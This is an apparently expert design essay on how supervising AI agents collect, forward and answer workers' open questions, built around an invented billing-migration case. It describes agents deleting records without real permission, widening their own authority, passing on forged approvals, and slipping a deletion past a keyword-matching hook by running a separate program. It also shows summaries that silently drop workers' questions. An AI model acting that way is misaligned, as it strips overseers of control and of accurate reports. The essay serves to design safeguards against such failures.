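| Signal corruption | 36.8% | An amount in cents carries the label "euros" | 75.4% |
| Data gap | 29.1% | Invoices arrive without a currency | 82.5% |
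| Referential drift | 27.3% | "Customer number" means the old number to one worker and the new one to another | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | 6.8% | A worker set up to write descriptions has to reconcile accounts | 49.5% |

The last column comes from later test runs. In that column, "settled" means that no further clarification was needed, though the answer may still have been wrong.

AgentAsk runs on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues first trained it to imitate a stronger model's decisions about when to ask and whom. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each question that settled a problem, a penalty for each that didn't, and another for asking too often. The reward also included the system's final score. When they trained on the final score alone, accuracy on one set of coding problems dropped by almost four points.

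Adding the module to four existing multi-agent systems raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 4.69 points, but that came from a version that used GPT-5 instead of the trained module to ask the questions. The abstract also puts the added delay below 10%, but in the detailed results it reached 19% on one benchmark. With GPT-5, the delay was 21% to 40%.

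The agents doing the work ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, and stronger agents may leave fewer such errors to catch. The benchmarks also have known right answers, and AgentAsk can only question the two agents on either side of a message. It could help with the 30 billing questions that the files can answer, but it would put the 8 human-only questions to an agent that has no right to decide them.

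### How many questions one agent can answer

Every question also takes up the supervising agent's time, and a simple queueing model shows when this becomes a problem. Suppose questions arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and the supervising agent answers them one at a time, in order. While busy, it answers an average of μ questions an hour, and the time each answer takes varies according to an exponential distribution. The agent is then busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time, and an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) questions are open. Dividing that average by λ gives the average time from question to answer, 1/(μ − λ) hours.

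If each of the ten billing workers asks two questions an hour, the supervising agent receives 20 an hour. If each answer takes it 2 minutes, it can answer up to 30 an hour (all invented figures). A worker then gets its answer after 1/(30 − 20) of an hour, or 6 minutes.

| Questions an hour | Share of time busy | Average time to an answer |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
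| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes |

Increasing the rate from 20 questions an hour to 28 makes the wait five times as long. At 28, an average of 14 questions are open, though the supervising agent can appear to be just keeping up because it still answers every question eventually.

A human is much slower. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes per question, because questions arrive one by one and the person has to read up on each before answering. They can then answer at most 6 an hour. If they received all 20 questions each hour, the backlog would grow by 14 an hour and reach 56 after a four-hour morning. If they received only the human-only questions, which are 8 out of 50 in the billing case, they would get 3.2 an hour, and each would be answered about 21 minutes after it arrived, on average.

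Real waits will differ from these. A worker that stops while it waits asks nothing more in that time, which brings the 6 minutes down to about 4 with exactly ten workers. Bursts of questions make waits longer, and they are likely because the workers all start together and may run into the same gap. If all ten ask at once, the last one waits 20 minutes.

### What interruptions do to the supervising agent

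The two minutes don't include the effect of each question on the supervising agent's context window. Everything the agent reads stays there and competes for its attention with the rest of the job. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), an article on Martin Fowler's software development site, describes this problem in a Claude Code session with four workers. The supervising agent checked on the workers' progress twice, and each time its tool returned a worker's complete transcript, with tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) of reasoning and tool output, when a one-line status would have been enough.

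Garg asked the supervising agent to review the session, and it ranked these checks as more wasteful than the four workers' duplicated effort. He cautions that this is the agent's own account and that he had no measurements of each call. The evidence also comes from a single session and concerns status checks, not questions from workers. Still, the transcripts did enter the context and stay there, and Garg now instructs his supervising agents not to fetch a full transcript to answer a small question.

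The same rule makes sense for a question channel. Vstorm's `check_task` returns only a line containing the question. If a question and its background take 300 tokens (an invented figure), 20 questions an hour add 6,000 tokens, far less than one of Garg's transcripts. A worker could attach longer evidence as a file, which the supervising agent opens only if it needs to.

### The question queue

Storing the questions outside the supervising agent's context also means that they survive if the agent forgets them or the session ends. In such a question queue, each question is a record with fixed fields. Here are two records from the billing case, with invented details:

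| Field | A design choice | A missing permission |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Asked by | Workers 3 and 7 | Worker 4 |
| Question | Should the new system store addresses in one field or five? | May I delete these 212 duplicate customer records? |
| Context | The old system uses one field; the new invoice template needs the city separately | A file lists the records; 9 belong to customers with open refunds |
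| Options | One field, five fields | Delete, archive, leave |
| Worker's default | Five fields | Leave |
| Cost of error | 60 minutes of repairs | Possibly irreversible |
| Deadline | 14:00, when the import starts | None, since other records can go first |
| Who may answer | Supervising agent or human | The head of billing |
| If nobody answers | Use the default and mark it as an assumption | Leave the records alone and keep the question open |

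The first few fields follow Vstorm's advice to write specific questions, give context and offer options. Vstorm's *Questions Example* adds that a worker should ask one thing at a time. Fixed options also make it possible to check the answer. LangGraph can require a reply in a set format and reject anything else, so "do whatever seems best" would not pass as an answer to the question about deletion.

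The worker fills in most of the fields, but "who may answer" should come from the rules that people have set for the project. Otherwise, a worker that mistakes the duplicates for a technical detail would send the question to the supervising agent. The record also needs a status that distinguishes expired questions from answered ones. In the framework Makaio, a supervising agent waiting for a worker gets one status if the worker needs input and another if time has run out. In the Chaos Computer Club project, by contrast, an answer, a cancellation and an expired timer all trigger an event called OperatorAnswered, so the agent has to read the contents to find out whether anybody replied.

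Merging duplicate questions reduces the supervising agent's load, which makes a big difference when the agent is near its limit. If 8 of 28 questions an hour repeat others, merging them cuts the average time to an answer from 30 minutes to 6. Merging also corrects the error described earlier, where each worker counts only its own repairs. The merged record can add up the repairs for all the workers that asked, and the total may be high enough to send the question to a human.

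A record that merges questions from several workers should keep every asker, the earliest deadline and the strictest limit on who may answer. Requests for permission need more care, because two workers may both ask whether they can delete duplicates but mean different tables. A person who has seen only one worker's list would then approve the deletion of records they know nothing about. It is safer to merge requests for permission only if the merged record lists everything the answer will cover.

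The supervising agent minimizes total waiting by first answering the question with the most workers waiting per minute of answering time. Suppose one question takes 2 minutes and holds up four workers, and another takes 10 minutes and holds up one. Waiting adds up to 20 worker-minutes if the agent answers the short one first, and 58 if it answers the long one first. Under this rule, the question about the duplicates could go unanswered for days, because worker 4 moves other records in the meantime and nobody is held up. Questions should therefore rise in priority as they age, and human-only questions should go in a separate queue that the supervising agent's workload can't delay.

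### When nobody answers

If a question gets no answer within a reasonable time, Vstorm recommends that the worker go ahead with the most sensible default, document the assumption and note that the results may need revision. In its example, a sales analysis covers the full year because nobody specified a period. This works well for missing facts and for preferences that are easy to change later, because somebody can rerun the analysis.

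Even for ordinary questions, a short time limit can waste a person's effort. In a forum post titled *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes an agent that asked as many as ten questions at once, some of which needed research. Twice in one week, time ran out before the user had finished, the agent went on without the answers, and the user lost what they had written. This is one person's experience, but a plausible one. A limit should allow for the number of questions and the work they require, and the software should keep partial answers.

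The rule is different when the worker needs permission. If nobody answers, it doesn't act. Noting that the results may need revision won't restore a deleted customer record. A timeout also can't replace a decision, because it happens whether the person would have agreed, is asleep, or never received the question.

Silence works badly as consent. In the queueing model, the chance that a question is still open after t hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t). If a person can answer 6 questions an hour and receives 3.2, about 25% are still open after half an hour. On a busy day, when they receive 5 an hour, 61% are. If the software treated half an hour of silence as a "yes", it would grant that 61% of permissions by default, and none of them would reflect anyone's view of the records. A worker could also get nearly any permission by asking at night, while the person is asleep.

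People sometimes agree that work will go ahead unless somebody objects by Friday, and a company can set up the same arrangement for agents. The permission then comes from the person who agreed to the rule beforehand, knowing what it covered, and not from the silence. A supervising agent has no authority to introduce such a rule itself.

LangGraph's indefinite wait is safe in this respect because an interrupted worker never proceeds without a reply. But a forgotten question can hold up a job forever, so the queue should send reminders and show how long each question has been open. A reply may not be an approval. For companies that handle approvals in a separate system, LangChain advises treating the reply only as a sign that the operator is back, then looking up the decision in that system.

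A late approval can also be out of date. LangChain recommends that the worker reread the data after a long pause, before it changes anything. If the head of billing approves the 212 deletions on Wednesday and a customer has opened a refund on one of those records since Monday, the worker should leave that record alone and ask again.

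## Writing unknowns into reports and synthesis documents

Many workers have no way to ask questions while they work, or don't use the one they have. An unknown then reaches the supervising agent only if the worker writes it into its final report. It reaches a person only if the supervising agent includes it in the synthesis document, which merges several workers' reports.

### Workers that report only at the end

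Claude Code comes close to this design by default. According to Anthropic, it removes `AskUserQuestion`, the tool for asking the user questions, from ordinary workers even if a developer lists it in the worker's definition. A fork skips this filter and gets exactly the tools of the conversation it copies. A developer who adds the tool to a billing worker's definition and never tests it may wrongly believe that the worker can ask the user questions.

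According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the worker returns a single text result, and the supervising agent sees none of the steps behind it. If a billing worker finds two definitions of "active customer" in the company's files and picks one, the supervising agent learns of the choice only if the result mentions it.

Workers running in the background are an exception, because they keep a tool for messaging other agents. If any other agent in the session has a name, Claude Code gives the worker a list of the agents it can write to, including the main conversation. Such a worker can ask the supervising agent a question during the work, but it can't ask the user. Some background workers also report through a tool named `SubagentHandback`. Anthropic's table of tools had no entry for it in September 2026, so a designer couldn't learn there whether it has a field for open questions.

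Permission prompts normally reach the user while the worker is still running. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that makes Claude Code deny any action that would wait for a prompt and lets the worker continue without it. With this setting on, the user no longer gets a prompt when the worker tries to delete the duplicates, and learns of the attempt mainly from the report.

A worker can also lose a question before writing it down. When Claude Code summarises the worker's older material, the summary may leave out a question from the first hour. A run can also end early because it reaches its turn limit or has an error connecting to the model. The supervising agent then gets partial output, without any questions the worker was saving for the last paragraph. It is better for the worker to write each question to a file as it comes up and put the list at the top of its report.

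The other drawback is delay. If a question arises at a random point in a three-hour task, the supervising agent hears of it 90 minutes later on average. Splitting each task into six half-hour tasks cuts the delay to 15 minutes, but ten workers then produce 60 reports instead of ten. Since Gulati and colleagues found that an answer about the goal loses most of its value within the first third of a run, a short read-only survey before the main work is probably better. The workers look through the records, report what they don't know and stop, then start the main work once somebody has answered.

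Claude Code partly supports this. A supervising agent can resume a finished worker with its full history and give it the answer. But the built-in read-only workers for exploring files and for planning can't be resumed, so the supervising agent has to put the answers into the brief for a new worker.

### Cursor's handoffs

The company behind the coding tool Cursor has run workers that ask no live questions on a much larger scale. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Wilson Lin, describes a system in which hundreds of agents built a web browser. Planners divide the work and can pass parts of it to subplanners. Each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with any other agent. When a worker finishes, it writes one handoff, which the software delivers to the planner that requested the task.

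The handoff covers what the worker did, along with its notes, concerns, deviations, findings, thoughts and feedback. None of these headings is specifically for questions, though "concerns" could hold them. The planner receives the handoff as a new message even if it had considered its own work done, and it can then plan further tasks, so a late concern can still change the project. But the planner doesn't know which worker picked up a task, and Lin describes no way for it to ask that worker for details.

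The system ran for a week, needed no human intervention after the start, and made up to about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour. Workers that only report at the end can evidently keep a big project moving. It is much less clear whether they raised the questions that people would have wanted to answer. The instructions called for a browser built from scratch, but some agents pulled in existing libraries that they could have written themselves. Lin blames his instructions, and for a later run he spelled out which libraries the agents must not use. He doesn't mention whether any agent had asked in a handoff what "from scratch" allowed.

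Lin also found that demanding perfect code in every commit slowed everything down. He now accepts a small, steady rate of errors because other agents soon fix them. But if an agent drops a question that only a human can answer, other agents can't fix the error by answering it, and no test fails because the question is missing.

Some of Lin's advice on prompts needs adjusting for the same reason. He reports that "No TODOs, no partial implementations" works better than a reminder to finish. In a billing worker's brief, that rule might lead the worker to settle a question it should leave open. The brief should therefore add that an open question is an acceptable result. Lin also warns that when a prompt lists specific things to do, the model gives less weight to anything not on the list. Similarly, if a report template has fields for results and files but none for questions, the worker may give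 questions less weight.

Cursor's experience is another reason not to collect all questions in one shared file. In an earlier design, agents coordinated through a shared file and locked it while they used it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, and that some forgot to release the lock. Ten billing workers would avoid these problems if each had its own file.

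### What a merge leaves out

Short reports help a supervising agent because many detailed ones would fill its context window. One of Anthropic's sample prompts tells a worker to run the tests and report only the failing ones with their error messages. That is sensible for tests, but an agent working on billing that takes "report only" literally will leave out its questions.

The merge then shortens the reports again. These examples from the billing case are invented:

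| What goes missing | In a worker's report | In the synthesis document |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A qualifier | Code 2 probably means "partly paid", going by 40 invoices | Code 2 means "partly paid" |
| A source | The sales handbook defines active customers as those with an open contract | Active customers are those with an open contract |
| A minority finding | 200 invoices in this share have no currency | Invoices have a currency |
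| An open question | May the 212 duplicate records be deleted? | The workers found 212 duplicate records |

The minority finding is the easiest to leave out for a bad reason. Nine reports of complete invoices are not evidence against the tenth report, even though they look like strong evidence, because the workers examined different records and only one of them saw the 200 invoices in question.

Human organisations lose information in the same way. March and Simon call this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person up sees a conclusion that looks more certain than it is and has little to check it against, so whoever wrote the summary has in effect made part of the decision.

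A supervising agent is there to handle some doubts without passing them on to the people in charge. It can leave out a doubt over how to name a temporary file, but it should report the doubt behind a question that only a human should answer.

When people pass on something they have heard, they tend to leave out how reliable it was before they leave out the claim itself, mainly because they don't think about reliability unless something prompts them to. If language models behave similarly, a template that includes the question "How do you know this?" after each finding might help.

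There is direct evidence that models drop qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries stated the results more broadly. Most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

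Those models are old now, and the rates may not hold for current ones. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the earlier ones, so designers can't assume that later models have fixed the problem. The study also measured overgeneralisation in summaries of scientific texts, not the loss of questions from workers' reports. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest testing models for overgeneralisation and lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Their result also suggests that telling the supervising agent to summarise accurately won't be enough.

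### How many questions survive

Even a fairly careful agent loses many open questions when merging happens more than once. If each merge has probability q of keeping a question open, a share q^n remains after n merges. If q is 0.8 (an invented figure), 80% remain after one merge, 64% after two and 51% after three.

The billing case can easily involve two steps. The supervising agent merges the ten reports into the synthesis document, then summarizes that document in a short message, which may be all that the people in charge read. On average, about 5 of the 8 human-only questions remain after both steps. In Claude Code, a question from the third layer of workers goes through three merges, because only the top worker's summary returns to the main conversation. About 4 of the 8 would remain after three merges.

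The chance that all eight questions survive two steps is 0.64^8, or about 3%. For a 90% chance of keeping all eight, each step would have to keep each question with a probability of about 99.3%. These figures assume that the losses are independent, which they probably aren't, because an agent may cut or copy the whole section on open questions. The average number kept would still be about 5, but all eight would survive more often than 3% of the time.

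A question is more likely to survive the first merge if several workers raise it. If three workers raise the same question and the merge keeps or drops each copy independently, the probability that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.2^3, or about 99%. The probability is 80% for a question raised by only one worker, such as the question about the duplicates, which only worker 4 found.

### One report, merged badly and merged well

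Here is worker 4's report, with invented details:

> I moved 18,400 of 18,612 customer records. The other 212 look like duplicates and are still in the old system.
>
> Code 2 in the invoice table probably means "partly paid". This fits the 40 invoices I checked, but no file defines the code.
>
> **Open questions**
>
> 4-1. May I delete the company's 212 apparent duplicate customer records, listed in duplicates.csv, from the old system? Nine belong to customers with open refunds. This question is for the head of billing, and the records will stay where they are until it is answered.

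A bad synthesis of the ten reports might contain this passage:

> The workers have moved almost all customer records. A final clean-up will remove a small number of duplicates. Code 2 means "partly paid".

It presents a question as a plan and omits the nine customers with open refunds. The reader can't tell that worker 4 asked for permission or that the meaning of code 2 is based on 40 invoices. It still reads well, and a busy person would probably approve it.

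A good synthesis is longer:

> Worker 4 moved 18,400 of 18,612 customer records and left 212 possible duplicates in place.
>
> Code 2 probably means "partly paid" (worker 4, from 40 invoices; no written definition found).
>
> The workers raised 50 questions. Company files answered 30, the supervising agent decided 12 design choices, and 8 need a person. The full list is attached.
>
> 4-1. May the company's 212 duplicate customer records, listed in duplicates.csv, be deleted from the old system? Nine belong to customers with open refunds. For the head of billing. Until there is an answer, the records stay where they are. [Link to worker 4's report]

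The other seven questions would follow in the same form. The supervising agent may summarise the results in its own words but may not rewrite the questions.

### Keeping the questions intact

That synthesis relies on an open-question list, the part of a report that states unresolved unknowns as separate, numbered items. Each worker writes a list, and the synthesis document reproduces the items word for word. Ordinary software should do the copying, because a model may reword a question while trying to improve it. Claude Code can run a script that directs many workers and returns one combined result, and such a script could copy the lists directly.

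A tool with fixed fields would make the items easier to find. Claude Code already has one for code reviews, called `ReportFindings`. According to Anthropic, it records a file, a summary and a failure scenario for each finding, and the software displays the findings as a list. A similar tool for open questions could require the same fields as the question queue.

Copying questions word for word also preserves bad wording. Outside its original report, "May these be deleted?" doesn't tell readers what "these" refers to, so every question has to make sense alone. If all 50 questions are copied into one list, the 8 meant for people are hard to spot. The software can sort the questions by who may answer them and put similar ones side by side, as long as it leaves the text and the numbers unchanged.

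Agents should also mark answered items as answered instead of deleting them, so that the list only grows. At one stage, Lin had Cursor's agents frequently rewrite their notes file instead of adding to it, to keep them from drifting over long runs. That makes sense for a plan, but rewriting a question list adds another merging step where items can get lost.

Links to the original reports let a reader find the qualifiers and sources that the synthesis left out. Claude Code keeps each worker's full transcript in a separate file, which survives when the software summarises the main conversation. Since November 2026, Anthropic has also let users reopen a worker that finished earlier in the session and send it a message, so the head of billing could ask worker 4 how it recognised the duplicates.

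But few people will follow a link without a reason. Reading all ten reports would take an hour if each were 1,500 words and the reader managed 250 words a minute (invented figures). A link beside each question works better than ten links at the end, because it leads to the one passage that matters for the decision. Claude Code deletes the transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that may have to explain a deleted customer record two years later needs to store them elsewhere.

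Counting questions can show that some are missing, even when nobody knows which ones. The number of questions that went in should equal the number answered, decided and still open. In the billing case, 50 = 30 + 12 + 8. If the synthesis document lists only 5 open questions, the total is 47 and somebody can look for the other three. Software should do the counting from the workers' own lists, since an agent that has forgotten three questions will probably leave them out of both totals. Matching the item numbers is better still, because it identifies the missing questions and still works when the supervising agent merges two that overlap.

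The last remedy is a check that rejects any report without a list. Claude Code can run a developer's script whenever a worker finishes, and the script can look for the heading and either at least one item or the word "None". If the list is missing, the supervising agent can resume the worker and ask for it. This distinguishes a worker that had no questions from one that forgot to report them, but a worker that noticed nothing, or withheld what it noticed, can still pass by writing "None". An empty list is worth a second look when the other nine workers raised five or six questions each from similar records.

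The same kind of script can check the synthesis document before it goes to anyone. It checks that every item number from the ten reports appears in the merged list with a status. It can also compare each status with the field that names who may answer the item. If that field names the head of billing for item 4-1 but the supervising agent has marked the item "decided", the script can reject the document. As in the question queue, this comparison works only if the field comes from the project's rules.

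## Setting what the supervising agent may answer

If nobody tells a supervising agent which questions it may answer, it decides for itself, and a question queue only records its decisions. The people in charge can set its authority by letting it do three things: answer questions from the record, make choices within limits a human has set, and forward questions.

### The three powers

To answer from the record, the supervising agent finds the answer in the company's data or in something a person wrote, and cites the passage so that others can check it. Another agent's notes don't count as a source. If worker 3 guesses what "active customer" means and writes the guess into a shared file, a supervising agent that later cites the file is treating the guess as a company rule, though nobody made that rule. The supervising agent also needs to know why a worker couldn't open a file. If someone deliberately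 closed the file to that worker, quoting from it gets around the restriction.

The power to choose covers questions where several answers would work. The limits have to be specific, as in this invented example from the billing case:

> The supervising agent may decide how the new tables store existing data, if customers won't see the difference and the change takes less than two hours to undo. It records each choice with a reason. It may not delete data, change an amount or contact a customer. This authority ends when the import is complete.

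A vaguer grant of authority, such as "settle minor issues yourself", lets the supervising agent decide what counts as minor, and so in effect decide how much authority it has.

When the supervising agent forwards a question, it passes on the worker's wording and keeps any recommendation separate. It should also forward any question it isn't sure it may answer, because otherwise it can widen its own limits by interpreting them generously.

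The supervising agent checks the list of human-only questions first, then the record, then its limits, and forwards whatever is left. It can answer a human-only question only if a person has already made a written decision that covers exactly what the worker wants to do. For example, a policy of "merging duplicates during migrations" doesn't cover deleting records with open refunds.

For the billing case, with invented details, the powers work out like this:

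| Question | Power | What the supervising agent does | What would change this |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| What does "active customer" mean? | Answer from the record | Quotes the sales handbook | A conflicting definition from another department |
| Does code 2 mean "partly paid"? | Answer from the record, provisionally | Replies "probably", cites the 40 invoices and notes that no file defines the code | A written definition |
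| One address field or five? | Choose within limits | Picks five and logs the reason | Repairs that would take more than two hours |
| Keep the old invoice numbers or issue new ones? | Forward | Sends both options to a person, because customers see the numbers | A decision in the original brief |
| May worker 4 delete the 212 duplicate records? | Forward | Sends the question to the head of billing, and the records stay | A written permission that covers these records |

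### A borderline question

One worker found 200 invoices with no currency and wants to enter "euros". Suppose bank statements show euro payments for 188 of them, and the other 12 are unpaid.

There is a good case for letting the supervising agent say yes. The currency of a payment is a fact, and the bank statements show it for nearly all the invoices. A person would check the same statements and take longer. The worker can mark all the entries it makes, so anyone could reverse them in minutes.

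One reason to forward the question is that the company sent these invoices to customers, and filling in the missing currency would add something the company never stated. The agent is not allowed to change an amount, and turning "100" into "100 euros" arguably does that. The currency also matters most for the 12 unpaid invoices, because somebody still has to pay them, and for these the agent would only be inferring it from what the customers usually do.

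The best solution is to split the question. The supervising agent can say which currency customers paid in, citing the bank statements for the 188 invoices. The head of billing decides whether the worker may write a currency into invoices the company has already issued, and this is one of the 8 questions that go to a person. Meanwhile, the worker can store the likely currency in a separate field, marked as inferred.

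### Information and permission

The question about the currency is a request for both information and permission. Anyone who knows a fact can supply it, but only someone with authority over the records can permit a change to them. A supervising agent can learn a lot by reading every file in the company, but doing so doesn't give it any authority.

The wording of a question doesn't reliably show whether the worker needs a fact or permission. Suppose worker 4 asks, "Does the company want duplicate customer records?" The supervising agent finds a guideline against duplicates, answers "no" and cites it. Worker 4 then deletes 212 records. The answer was accurate and sourced, but nobody had permitted the deletion. "May I treat code 2 as partly paid?" sounds like a request for permission, but the worker needs a fact.

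The supervising agent should therefore decide whether to answer a question based on what the worker will do with the answer. A field for this in the question record would help. If worker 4 has to write "I will delete the 212 records if the answer is no", both the agent and the software can identify the question as one for the head of billing.

### Relayed approval

After the head of billing has considered the duplicates, the supervising agent might write to worker 4, "The head of billing has approved the deletion." This is a relayed approval, one agent's report to another that a human has approved something, and it may be wrong.

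This can happen without any agent lying. The head of billing may have approved 203 deletions and held back the nine records with open refunds. Or they may have agreed to archive the records, and a summary shortened that to "approved". Or the supervising agent may have read the approval in a file written to mislead it. Worker 4 can't tell these cases apart, because it gets the same sentence each time.

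A relayed approval is more useful if it includes the person who approved, the time and the exact records, with a link to the original decision. It is better still if the worker's software can look up the decision in a store that agents can read but not change. Until someone has checked the approval, the worker can use the report to prepare, by backing up the 212 records and writing the deletion command without running it.

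A relayed refusal doesn't need the same check. If worker 4 wrongly believes the head of billing said no, the records stay where they are and somebody can correct the mistake later.

### What developers have written about authority between agents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training them. As of June 2026, the text uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (who build products on Claude) and users. A party's status depends on its role in the conversation, whether it is a human or a machine. A Claude model that directs subagents is therefore their operator or user, and they should give its instructions the weight due to that role.

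Subagents have no authority over the supervising agent. Whatever they return is ordinary input, like a document or a search result, so the supervising agent should treat any instruction in it as information and not as a command.

Anthropic also covers text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator. Without verification, Claude should be wary of trusting it more than it would trust the user, though it can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. The same reasoning supports being less wary of relayed refusals than of relayed approvals. An operator can also raise a user's level of trust to its own but no higher. A similar limit makes sense for a supervising agent, which can't pass on a permission it never had.

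The constitution sets out what Anthropic wants, but Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The constitution has only a short passage on subagents, and Anthropic expects to add more detailed guidance on such settings. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique on LessWrong, says the constitution "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication", which slightly overstates the gap.

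OpenAI also ranks instructions by who gives them. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models, describes a chain of command with different levels of authority for OpenAI, developers and users. To apply this ranking to a team of agents, a designer has to decide which level of authority a supervising agent's messages get.

An agent can have access to a tool without having the authority to use it. In the beta version of OpenAI's multi-agent feature, subagents share the tools available to the whole request. If one of those tools deletes records, a billing worker can delete duplicate records even if no one has authorized it to.

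### Claude Code's permission rules

Claude Code has some of these distinctions built in. According to Anthropic, a worker treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction, including corrections partway through a task, but acts on them within its own permission settings. No agent's message can change those settings or the project's standing instructions, or substitute for the user's approval.

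When a permission prompt names a specific worker, the user can refuse the requested action without stopping that worker. Anthropic adds that in agent teams, a worker can't get around a refusal by asking another worker to do the same thing.

Reports from workers arrive under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval in them are the worker's words and carry no authority from the user. Before the supervising agent reads a report, the software also scans it for text that imitates Claude Code's own messages and inserts a backslash so that it reads as ordinary text. If the report mentions settings that switch off permission checks, the software adds a warning line.

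The scan doesn't determine whether a report is malicious. The plain sentence "the head of billing approved this" doesn't seem to match any pattern Anthropic lists, so the header is the main safeguard against it.

The rules leave some gaps that a designer has to close:

- A lasting answer to one worker's prompt applies to the whole session. If the head of billing allows a deletion command for the rest of the session, the supervising agent and the other nine workers can use it too. For anything irreversible, a person should approve one action at a time.
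- Workers can inherit loose settings. If the main conversation skips permission prompts, its workers do too, apart from a few actions that no mode approves automatically. A stricter setting in a worker's own definition has no effect.
- Advance approval can cover too much. Anthropic suggests approving common operations beforehand to cut down on prompts, which is sensible for reading files. But if a designer approves a general database command, the approval may include deletions.

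A script that runs before each tool call can enforce a limit more firmly than a prompt to the model. In one of Anthropic's examples, such a script lets a worker read a database but blocks any command containing words such as DELETE or UPDATE. The script checks only the text of the command, so it would not block a worker from running a separate program that contains the deletion. A safer option is to give the worker a database account without permission to delete anything.

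### Plan approvals without a review

Plan approval in agent teams is an exception to these rules, because the lead's session automatically approves workers' plans without asking the user.

Claude Fast's *Claude Code Agent Teams*, a guide from a seller of add-ons for Claude Code that was online in April 2026, describes plan approval as a real review. The lead reads each plan and either approves it or rejects it with feedback, in which case the worker revises the plan and resubmits it. According to the guide, the user can give the lead criteria in advance, such as rejecting any plan that changes the structure of a database without a migration. By October, however, Anthropic's documentation stated that the lead doesn't review the plans.

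The approval now shows only that a worker finished its read-only phase and submitted a plan. A company that set up its billing project from the spring guide may still have review rules in the lead's prompt, but the lead can no longer apply them before the approval. The project's synthesis document could correctly say that the lead's session approved all ten plans, and most readers would assume that somebody had checked them.

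Permission checks still apply to later actions, so the automatic approval doesn't by itself allow a worker to delete anything. But those checks won't catch a plan based on a misreading of "active customers", and reading the plan was the best chance to catch that mistake.

A designer who wants a real review can use two workers. The first has read-only access and returns a plan as its report. The supervising agent compares the plan with the brief, sends a human any part it isn't allowed to approve, and then starts a second worker to carry out the plan.

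Even if the lead really reviewed a plan, its review would be one agent's judgement within the limits the user set. Claude Fast recommends plan approval especially for database changes and other work that is hard to reverse. Those are also the plans a person is most likely to want to see, so a designer shouldn't assume the lead's review is enough.

### Automated reviewers

A system can also have software review actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated classifier reviews commands and changes to protected folders. According to Anthropic, it applies the same block and allow rules to each worker's actions as to the main conversation's. When a worker finishes, the classifier also reviews its work and final report before the supervising agent receives the report.

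The classifier also checks messages between agents and can block them. If one agent tells another that the user has approved something, the classifier treats the claim as untrusted input, not as confirmation from the user.

Unlike a supervising agent approving its own workers' actions, the classifier has no project to finish, so a deadline gives it no reason to be lenient. It also doesn't tire after reviewing many commands, as a person might.

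Still, when the classifier lets an action through, it has only failed to find a problem under its rules. Suppose it passes 2% of the actions that a person would refuse, and the workers attempt 50 such actions in a year (invented figures). On average, one gets through each year. If that action changes the format of some addresses, somebody can fix them, but if it deletes a record that a customer needs in a dispute, the record may be impossible to recover.

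A person who turns on auto mode gives general permission in advance. That permission is legitimate for the kinds of action they had in mind, as long as they know what the mode covers. The mode should not cover questions reserved for a human. In the billing case, the designer could add a rule that blocks all agents from making deletions, and have a person carry out approved deletions separately.

### How much authority to give

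Whoever sets the supervising agent's limits has to weigh a person's time against the risk of wrong answers. If the agent forwards only the 8 human-only questions, the person spends 24 minutes on them. Forwarding the 12 design choices as well would raise that to an hour. Letting the agent answer all 50 questions would save the person the 24 minutes, but wrong answers to the 8 human-only questions may do the most harm.

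Besides speed, people who favour wide authority can cite the supervising agent's broader view of the work. It has heard from all ten workers, while a person answering a single prompt may not realise that the action conflicts with what worker 7 is doing. Anthropic counts needless check-ins on simple tasks among Claude's possible faults. It also wants Claude to respect standards that users wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they already use. A supervising agent that forwards every such detail leaves people doing much of the work they wanted to delegate.

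The case for limiting what the supervising agent may answer is strongest when nobody has stated a preference or when an act can't be undone. The supervising agent may infer from old emails that the company would be happy with new invoice numbers. If it is wrong, the worker gets a confident answer, the report lists the question as settled, and the person who would have objected never hears of it. By comparison, forwarding a question needlessly takes someone a few minutes and may delay the work.

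Accountability is another reason to keep the supervising agent's authority narrow. Anthropic also wants Claude to remain cautious. It says Claude should avoid needless check-ins, but also actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks for them.

These arguments mostly concern different questions, so a designer doesn't have to choose one level of authority for everything. It makes sense to give the supervising agent wide authority over facts with a source and design choices that are easy to undo, but narrow authority over permissions and irreversible acts. The hard cases are preferences that a company could change later at some expense, such as how to number its invoices.

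For those, it is reasonable to start with narrow limits and widen them one category at a time, once a person has reviewed enough of the agent's choices. Even if the head of billing reviews all 12 design choices and would reverse none of them, 12 is too few. An agent that gets 22% of such choices wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 12 right (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, 60 choices without a reversal would rule out error rates above about 5%.

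This assumes that the choices are independent and of similar difficulty. Sixty good decisions about address fields are weak evidence that the agent should decide how to number invoices. The head of billing should also check some answers the agent took from the record, because a choice the agent mistook for a fact won't appear in its log of choices.

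## How supervising agents mishandle questions, and how to test for it

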